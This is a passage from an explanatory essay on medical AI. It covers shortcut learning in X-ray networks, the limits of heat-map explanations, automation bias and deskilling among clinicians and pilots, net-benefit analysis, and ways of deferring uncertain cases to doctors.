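- They ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs. This gave an AUC of 0.861.
- They trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two.
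- They scored the pneumonia network separately at each hospital, where the clue is useless because every X-ray shares it. The AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.
- They built new training sets with the same total number of pneumonia cases but different shares from each hospital. When one hospital supplied most of the cases, the network did better on new X-rays from the same two places, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

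The Indiana result was no worse than the results within each hospital. The network had probably not become worse at reading lungs when it moved. The original 0.931 had given it credit for something else. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.)

A test at another hospital exposed this shortcut, but such tests won't expose every shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way published ones had been trained, with Covid-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. Heat maps suggested they were using the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between images,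 which shifted the predicted odds of Covid more than swapping random patches did.

The networks also used the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in the outside data as well. Some of their performance on that data may therefore also have come from shortcuts. To rule this out, a hospital has to alter the suspected detail and see whether the prediction changes.

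### Whether current models still do it

Tests in *RoentMod* (2025) indicated that state-of-the-art diagnostic models may still take shortcuts. The tests used a tool that edits real chest X-rays, for example to add signs of a disease while keeping the patient's anatomy, and radiologists judged the edits accurate. The paper suggests a cause that the older studies had neglected. Developers often train one model to recognise many conditions, and it can learn to treat one condition as evidence of another because they tend to occur together. Such a model could miss a patient who has only one of them.

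*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) discusses an older example of a network that detects collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. The network's AUC was 0.940 on X-rays that showed a drain and 0.770 on those that didn't. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the network was less accurate for the patients who needed it more. The paper reports similar results from a similar analysis of several newer models, which learn from images paired with text, and all of them were poorly calibrated.

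This evidence doesn't show how common shortcuts are in the products that hospitals buy. *RoentMod* says only that the models "may" use them. A network can also use a shortcut for some patients and real signs of disease for others. The network in the Swedish breast-screening trial probably relied on more than shortcuts, since recognising the scanner alone would have been unlikely to increase the number of cancers found. A hospital with different equipment would still need to check that the network works there.

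### Whether manual methods escape

Distribution shift affects manual methods too. Suppose a city hospital tests a bedside score and finds that 20% of patients with three points die. A rural clinic sees milder cases, and only 8% of its three-point patients die. Doctors there who rely on the 20% figure will transfer too many patients to the city hospital. The score is miscalibrated at the clinic, even if it still ranks patients well.

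A score can also become worse at ranking patients. CURB-65 gives a point for being 65 or over, and almost everyone in a nursing home gets that point, so it no longer separates one patient from another. Changes in treatment can affect scores too. NEWS2 adds two points for a patient on extra oxygen, so totals will rise if nurses start giving oxygen more freely, even if patients are no sicker.

In each of these examples, a doctor can find the cause by going through the items, and many data errors can be found the same way. CURB-65's threshold for urea is 7 millimoles per litre, but American laboratories usually report urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, for which the equivalent threshold is about 20. A program that compared the American figure with 7 would wrongly give most patients a point. Anyone who added up a few scores by hand would notice. If a network received the wrong units,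 doctors might see only that its predictions had become strange.

In January 2003, a commuter aircraft crashed after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. Mechanics had set up its elevator controls incorrectly, but US investigators found that the aircraft was also loaded too far towards the tail. The airline had added up the load correctly, but it used standard average weights for passengers and bags, which were too low because Americans had become heavier. Once investigators had compared the averages with the weights of real passengers, the FAA could correct the method by raising a few numbers.

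A simple formula does not guarantee that test results will hold in service. Version 1 of the sepsis model was a weighted sum with fixed weights, and it still failed in new hospitals. Wong and colleagues name likely reasons, including the use of antibiotics as an input. A nurse who saw "antibiotics ordered" on a public list of inputs could have objected that the order comes too late to be a warning. But Epic's weights were not public, so outside researchers had to work out the problem from the timing of the predictions, much as they would have for a neural network.

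The repair also complicates the case for transparency, because the new model worked better than the regression it replaced, even though it is harder to follow. Epic addressed the faults in the inputs and definitions and let hospitals tune the model on their own patients. People can fix an opaque model if they understand what its input data mean.

Recalibrating a model doesn't require knowing how it works either. If the rural clinic records eight deaths among 100 patients who score three points, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%, so the clinic can reject the 20% figure and replace it. A hospital can do the same for patients to whom a network gives similar risks. This corrects the average risk for each group but doesn't change what the ranking is based on, so the pneumonia network would still rank patients partly by hospital.

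Those reasons are hardest to correct when the input is an image. Zech and colleagues' network received pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 positions, with no separate "hospital" input to delete. Developers can crop out the side markers, balance the number of cases from each hospital and retrain the network, but they have to know about a shortcut before they can remove it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have documented shortcuts well in the behaviour of medical networks, but have not established the mechanism inside the networks.

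## Whether explanations and human supervision catch wrong predictions

A hospital that can't rule out shortcuts in a network may still use it, with software explaining each prediction and a doctor making the final decision. If the network has relied on a side marker instead of the lungs, the explanation should show this, and the doctor should overrule the prediction. This works only if the explanation reflects what the network did and the doctor notices that something is wrong and can still make the diagnosis without help.

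### How a heat map is made

The usual explanation for a network's prediction about an image is a heat map. Most heat maps start from the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if one pixel changed slightly. A program calculates this for every pixel and colours the pixels where it is largest.

The blood-pressure network's only inputs are the pressures in the two arms, so its heat map would have two squares. For a patient with 140 in the left arm and 120 in the right, raising the left-arm pressure by one point would raise the score by about 0.04, and raising the right-arm pressure by one point would lower it by the same amount. Many heat maps show only the size of these effects, so both squares would be equally bright. They would be just as bright if the two readings were swapped, although a higher left-arm pressure would then be reassuring. A doctor could see from the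 heat map that the network used both arms, but not that it compares them.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced a network's prediction, but not what in that part mattered. When the map highlights part of a lung, the network may have responded to the cloudy patch that pneumonia causes, the outline of the heart, or a texture that came from the X-ray machine. Doctors have to guess which, and they tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves.

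Researchers have refined the basic method in several ways. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that change gradually from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the blank. Grad-CAM uses gradients from one of the network's last layers and produces a coarser patch of colour. Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients as it works backwards through the network.

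### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat map should differ from the trained network's. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even after they had randomised every layer.

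In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to giving CT scans random diagnoses. If the explanation is the same as it was with the real diagnoses, it can't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

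The failed maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network. Integrated gradients also shows the object's outline whatever the network's weights, because it multiplies by each pixel's own value and so always gives a black background pixel zero. In the test with random weights, the positive and negative values in these maps became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

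A map that passes these tests depends on the weights, but it may still not help a doctor judge a prediction. In a Harvard Catalyst article about a 2022 study of chest X-rays, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says heat maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Ghassemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about individual patients and recommend thorough validation instead. They accept that explanations can help developers look for faults in a network as a whole. The Covid researchers used heat maps this way, but they had to alter the images to confirm what they suspected, which a doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't do.

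### Doctors with a biased network

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a faulty network. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

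The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with a network's predictions. The network was reasonably accurate for three of the six, but the team had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased version, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased network highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle see that the prediction was based on the bones instead of the lungs.

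| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy with the standard network | Accuracy with the biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |

Without any help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased network lowered it by 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no network.

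On these averages, the network without heat maps would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about a fifth of patients. With heat maps, the limit would be about a third. A hospital would therefore gain more from finding out how often its network is biased than from adding the maps. The participants were not radiologists, and radiologists might be quicker to question a map that highlights the spine. But hospitals often buy such software for clinicians who have no radiologist available.

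### Whether newer explanations do better

Later experiments with heat maps have also found little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a network's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

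Prototype networks seem more promising, because they compare parts of an image with parts of training images, as in the design Rudin proposed. For *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues built one that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age without help, then with the network's predictions, and finally with matching images as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, but the last improvement could be due to chance or practice.

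The effect of the explanations also varied widely between people. Some of the ten did worse with the explanations than with the predictions alone, and neither experience nor anything else the team knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The explanations made participants slightly more confident in their estimates but did not make them rely on the network more appropriately.

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words that a doctor can dispute. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 difficult cases to 101 American radiologists. Some had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher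 than those without help, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists spot errors, but their other results give this little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. The rate was much higher with the ranked list, at 63–80%. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice. Their lead remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

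In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, doctors could revise their diagnoses after seeing a model's answer and again after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

Some experiments have had better results. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people online to classify excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Participants who started with the wrong answer were more likely to correct it when they saw an explanation, even if the AI's recommendation was also wrong. But participants had to understand a sentence, which most people can check for themselves. *Human-AI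 Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

Newer explanations can raise average accuracy, especially when the model's advice is good. There is much less evidence that they help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors follow wrong advice from people as well as from machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

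Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists and other doctors both did much worse when the advice was wrong, and about 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both cases with wrong advice wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. A hospital can't assume that doctors who say they distrust a network will check it more carefully.

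Everyone in this experiment received advice, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from wrong advice hurting and how much from right advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy well below that baseline.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

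| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may differ in size in a clinic, where mistakes have consequences and an AI system would be wrong less often. But a lower error rate could lead radiologists to miss a larger share of the system's mistakes, because they would have less reason to look for them.

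Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. Of the scans that the AI system wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without it.

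A network can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the same effect in simulated flying. Students responded correctly to 97% of events when they watched the gauges themselves. With an automated aid that usually alerted them, they responded to only 59% of the events it missed, although the gauges still showed everything they needed.

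The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

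After adjustment, those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only half their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but wrong advice still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

### Why some advice is easier to check

AI help has worked best when a doctor can check it quickly. In a randomised trial reported by Sánchez, software marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor could then look at each marked spot and decide whether it was a growth. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

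Checking a diagnosis can take as much work as making one. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the doctors couldn't tell when to accept GPT-4's advice, although the trial did not test this explanation.

If it is correct, it favours manual methods such as CURB-65, which a doctor can check in a minute. But the doctor still has to do the check. If a computer calculates NEWS2 from a mistyped breathing rate, a busy nurse may accept the total as readily as a neural network's output.

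### When a doctor and a network do better together

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose a network misses 10 of every 100 cancers and a radiologist misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist finds eight of the network's ten misses, and both miss only two cancers. But if the radiologist overlooks half of those eight because the network didn't flag them, both miss six. The separately written programs that failed together had the same problem, except that here the network's mistakes cause some of the radiologist's.

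The team also needs a rule for disagreements. If it recalls every woman whom either member flags, and each member wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, it could recall nearly 10% of healthy women.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses that doctors and language models had made independently for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. No doctor saw a model's answer first, so automation bias could not arise.

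In most hospitals, the doctor and the software would exchange information, which makes it harder to keep the doctor's judgment independent of the software's prediction. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice only when doctors ask for it.

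*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to improve how doctors and AI work together, with 70 clinicians. The doctor and the AI each made an assessment, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both. In the version of the study released in 2025, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment before making their own, 82% when they saw it afterward, and 75% with ordinary reference materials. The AI alone scored about 90%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so a summary of disagreements may offset some of the harm of seeing the AI's view first.

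The team beat the doctors but not the AI, which is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to beat both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

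In the Swedish screening trial, a carefully designed team of people and a neural network found more cancers than two radiologists did, but the trial did not test the network alone.

A doctor who doesn't improve average results on written test cases may still be useful. Those cases contain no mislabelled scans or notes filed under the wrong patient, and a doctor may catch such errors when a network can't, though this depends on the doctor's skill.

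### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The main evidence that AI can weaken doctors' skills comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using software to find growths. As Sánchez explains, they compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

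| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall persisted after adjustment for other recorded differences.

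The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the result. A busier season may have left less time for each examination. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Trials have found that such software raises detection, yet Budzyń and colleagues found adenomas in about 25% of the patients whom the same centres examined with it, which is lower than the rate without it a few months earlier.

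Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have changed a habit, for example by relying on the software to mark growths and searching less actively on days without it. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the harm to patients examined on those days would be the same.

Later work has not settled the question. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) treat loss of skill as a measurable risk. They cite recent reviews, but these draw on the same kind of colonoscopy evidence and don't confirm it independently.

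### What happened to manual flying

Airlines have used automation for much longer, so they have more evidence. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983: operators have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine work, but automation has taken away the routine work that kept them skilled.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

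Fine control can also suffer when pilots get little practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. This fits the idea that skill depends on practice, but the study compared different groups instead of following the same pilots over time, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

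In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert that reported an increase in errors during manual flying. It warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In 2016, the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA had difficulty determining how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could not easily tell whether airlines were following its advice. A 2022 advisory circular gave more detailed guidance on training and practice but, like the alert, it is a recommendation.

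The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when an autopilot disconnects without warning. The aircraft was crossing the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost lift and fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

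The crew had a manual method for this failure. A written procedure for unreliable airspeed listed the nose angle and engine power that would have kept the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. French investigators concluded in their 2012 final report that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed with this procedure, so they did not use it. The two co-pilots at the controls had received no high-altitude training in the procedure or in flying by hand. The investigators also named other causes, including confusing signals in the cockpit, so lost skill alone does not explain the crash.

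### Keeping a manual method usable

A hospital might plan to use CURB-65 whenever its neural network fails. Doctors who hadn't used the score for years could look up its five items. But they would need practice to count a patient's breaths accurately, recognise new confusion, and realise that the network has failed. The pilots in the 747 simulator had the most trouble with this last kind of recognition.

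Manual methods also need up-to-date information. A pilot can calculate a helicopter's weight by hand only if someone has weighed the cargo and updated the helicopter's recorded empty weight since the last equipment change. If a company stopped keeping those records because a network now estimated the weight, even a pilot who knew the manual method would have the wrong numbers.

Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" assessments, in which trainee surgeons diagnose and plan treatment without AI. Such practice can harm patients if it is done on real cases. Based on the colonoscopy trial's figures, doctors who switched the software off for 100 examinations would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this risk, which is why pilots practise engine failures in simulators.

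When there is time, doctors can also record their own assessment before seeing the network's. The patient still benefits from the network, and the doctor practises on every case. The hospital can compare the two sets of answers to see whether the doctors or the network are getting worse. The extra step would reduce time savings like those in the Swedish trial.

The proposed helicopter weight estimator can't produce an estimate until takeoff. The pilot should already have calculated the weight by then, so no extra rule is needed to make the manual calculation come first.

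## Choosing a method for one decision, or dividing the cases

A hospital whose doctors still know how to use a written score can choose between the score and a neural network. To compare them, it has to weigh the ill patients doctors would find with each method against the healthy people they would treat by mistake. It can also use both by acting on the network's predictions for some patients and passing the others to a doctor.

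### Net benefit

One method can have better discrimination and another better calibration. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The model that ranked patients better had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the other, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these facts which model would lead to better decisions.

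Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure that can settle such questions in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It starts from p, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. Suppose p is 10%. Of ten patients who each have exactly this risk, one is ill on average, and the doctor thinks that treating all ten is only just worthwhile. Nine unnecessary treatments therefore do as much harm as one necessary treatment does good, so each counts for one ninth. For any p, this fraction is p/(1 − p), which gives the formula

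net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of ill patients treated (true positives), FP is the number of healthy people treated (false positives), and n is everyone assessed. Doctors can work out p by comparing harms. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary procedure, so patients should have the procedure if their risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

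The figures in the next table are invented. A hospital assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and p is 10%.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients treated | Healthy people treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, if the hospital resembles the training sites | 85% | 80% | 85 | 180 | 0.065 |
| Manual score | 75% | 80% | 75 | 180 | 0.055 |
| Network, if the hospital differs | 60% | 75% | 60 | 225 | 0.035 |

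The first result is 0.085 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.065, which is as good as treating 65 ill people and no healthy ones out of every 1,000. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does treating everyone, since 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9 = 0. Both methods are therefore worth using, and the network is better at a hospital like the training sites.

Choosing p is a value judgement, like setting the penalties in ACAS X. If the treatment had severe side effects, doctors might treat only patients whose risk was at least 20%, and each unnecessary treatment would then count a quarter as much as a necessary one. Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable values of p, so that doctors who disagree about p can still use the results.

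### The chance that the hospital is different

Before installing the network, the hospital may not know whether its patients and equipment are similar enough to those at the training sites. The network outperforms the manual score by 0.010 if they are, but does worse by 0.020 if they are not. Because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, the manual score is the better choice once the chance that they are not similar enough exceeds one third.

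Distribution shift can affect the manual score too, but this calculation assumes that the score works equally well everywhere. Suppose its sensitivity would fall to 65% if the hospital differed from the training sites, giving it a net benefit of 0.045. The network's net benefit would then be only 0.010 lower, and the manual score would be the better choice only if the chance that the hospital differed exceeded one half. If the score's sensitivity fell to 55%, both methods would have a net benefit of 0.035, and the hospital would have no reason to prefer the score.

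A hospital can only estimate the chance that it differs from the hospitals where the network works well, using the network's record elsewhere as a rough guide. If the network did badly at four of the ten outside hospitals that tested it, a new hospital should hesitate to put its own risk of poor results much below 40%.

### What a local test is worth

Suppose the chance that the hospital differs is exactly one third, and that a difference would not affect the manual score. Without a test, either method has an expected net benefit of 0.055. If a test could show for certain whether the hospital differed, the hospital would use the network when it did not differ (two times out of three) and the score when it did. This would raise the expected net benefit to 0.062, a gain equivalent to treating about seven more ill patients per 1,000. The test adds less when the choice is easier. With a 10% chance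 of a difference, the hospital would choose the network even without a test, and the test would add only 0.002.

The test can be small. The hospital could run the network silently on 400 patients, about 40 of whom would be ill, and adopt it if it found at least 30 of them. A network with a sensitivity of 85% would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 60% would pass about 4% of the time. The expected net benefit would be 0.061, nearly as high as with a perfect test. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 74% from one of 76% would take far more patients, but confusing the two would do little harm.

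In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the team first flagged every score of 23 or more. This caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine. The Philips figure is imprecise because it comes from 35 cancers, but scores were also clearly lower on that machine, with a median of 3 compared with 10 and 8 on the others. A hospital testing the product locally could notice such a gap in scores within days, without waiting to learn who had cancer.

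The team then chose a separate threshold for each machine: 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. On the Philips machine, the lower threshold caught four more cancers and raised about 190 more false alarms, or roughly 48 for each extra cancer. By the net benefit formula, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if doctors would recall a woman whose risk of cancer is about 2% or less. Even at that threshold, the product missed eight of the 35 cancers. The real results could be worse, because the team chose the thresholds and tested them on the same mammograms. Blum and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to stop using AI on some machines.

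### Dividing patients by the network's confidence

A hospital can often get better results by dividing patients between the network and doctors than by using either alone. The simplest way is to accept the network's very low and very high scores and have a doctor assess the patients whose scores fall in between.

In the invented example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients have scores in the middle, and 30 of these 300 are ill. The network would treat 18 of the 30, along with 120 healthy people. A doctor examining the same 300 would treat 24 of the ill and 54 of the healthy. Passing these patients to the doctor raises the total number of ill patients treated from 85 to 91 and cuts the number of healthy people treated from 180 to 114. The net benefit rises from 0.065 to 0.078.

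This takes 300 assessments by the doctor, or about 23 for each additional ill patient treated (or the equivalent in avoided treatments). The formula leaves out the doctor's time, so the hospital has to decide separately whether the gain justifies it. Choosing the cut-offs is also difficult. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), Bernstein, Chung and colleagues note that it is still unclear how hospitals should choose the score below which no radiologist needs to look at a mammogram.

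This method works only if the network tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. The LED network usually reported 100% confidence when it classified motors as lamps, so no confidence threshold could have caught those errors without also rejecting most of its correct answers.

*When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) uses more of the network's output. The method takes the images of, say, a handwritten 3 that the network recognises correctly, and averages the probability the network gives to each possible answer across those images. The network's answer for a new image counts as safe only if its probabilities are closer to this average than those of any known mistake. But a new kind of mistake could be closer to the average than the known ones, and the team tested the method only on handwritten digits and everyday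 photographs.

### Training a network to decline

Tran and Aygun (2026), in *WisdomNet*, train the network itself to decline difficult cases. They train an ordinary network with two possible answers and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they add a third output, "reject", and train the network further on those examples alone, with "reject" as the correct answer. They released the paper in October 2026, but *WisdomNet* (2021) had already described the method in a journal.

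The paper reports no errors by the new network on any of its main tests, but some of these tests were small. On 57 breast cancer cases, the original network made one error, while the new one made none but rejected about 10% of the cases. That left about 51 answers, and by the rule of three, a network that makes no errors in 51 answers could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. A test on 1,991 handwritten 4s and 9s gives stronger evidence. The original network made 11 errors, while the new one made none and rejected 84 images.

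The method requires an original network that is good but not perfect. On one dataset, when the original network's accuracy was below 91%, the new network rejected up to half the cases. If the original network makes no mistakes in training, the new one has no examples of what to reject. The LED network classified its training data perfectly, so this method could not have prepared it for motors. Tran and Aygun acknowledge that too few mistakes are a problem. They also leave open when to stop the extra training, which could eventually make the network reject everything.

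### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the cut-off so that the method has a known error rate. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 90%.

Suppose a network gives each scan a probability for each of three diagnoses. The hospital takes nine past scans that were not used in training and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. Each scan's misfit is one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis, and the largest of the nine is 0.70. For a new scan, the hospital keeps every diagnosis with a misfit of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

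- The network gives one patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, 5% of heart failure and 3% of chronic lung disease. The set contains only pneumonia, so the hospital accepts the answer.
- Another patient gets 55%, 35% and 10%. The set contains pneumonia and heart failure, so a doctor decides.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the nine old ones, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest misfit. The new scan's misfit will therefore be above 0.70 at most one time in ten, and the rest of the time its true diagnosis will be in the set. With 99 past scans, the hospital would use the 90th smallest misfit as the cut-off, so a single unusual scan would affect the result less. The one-in-ten limit holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets, so doctors have to decide more often.

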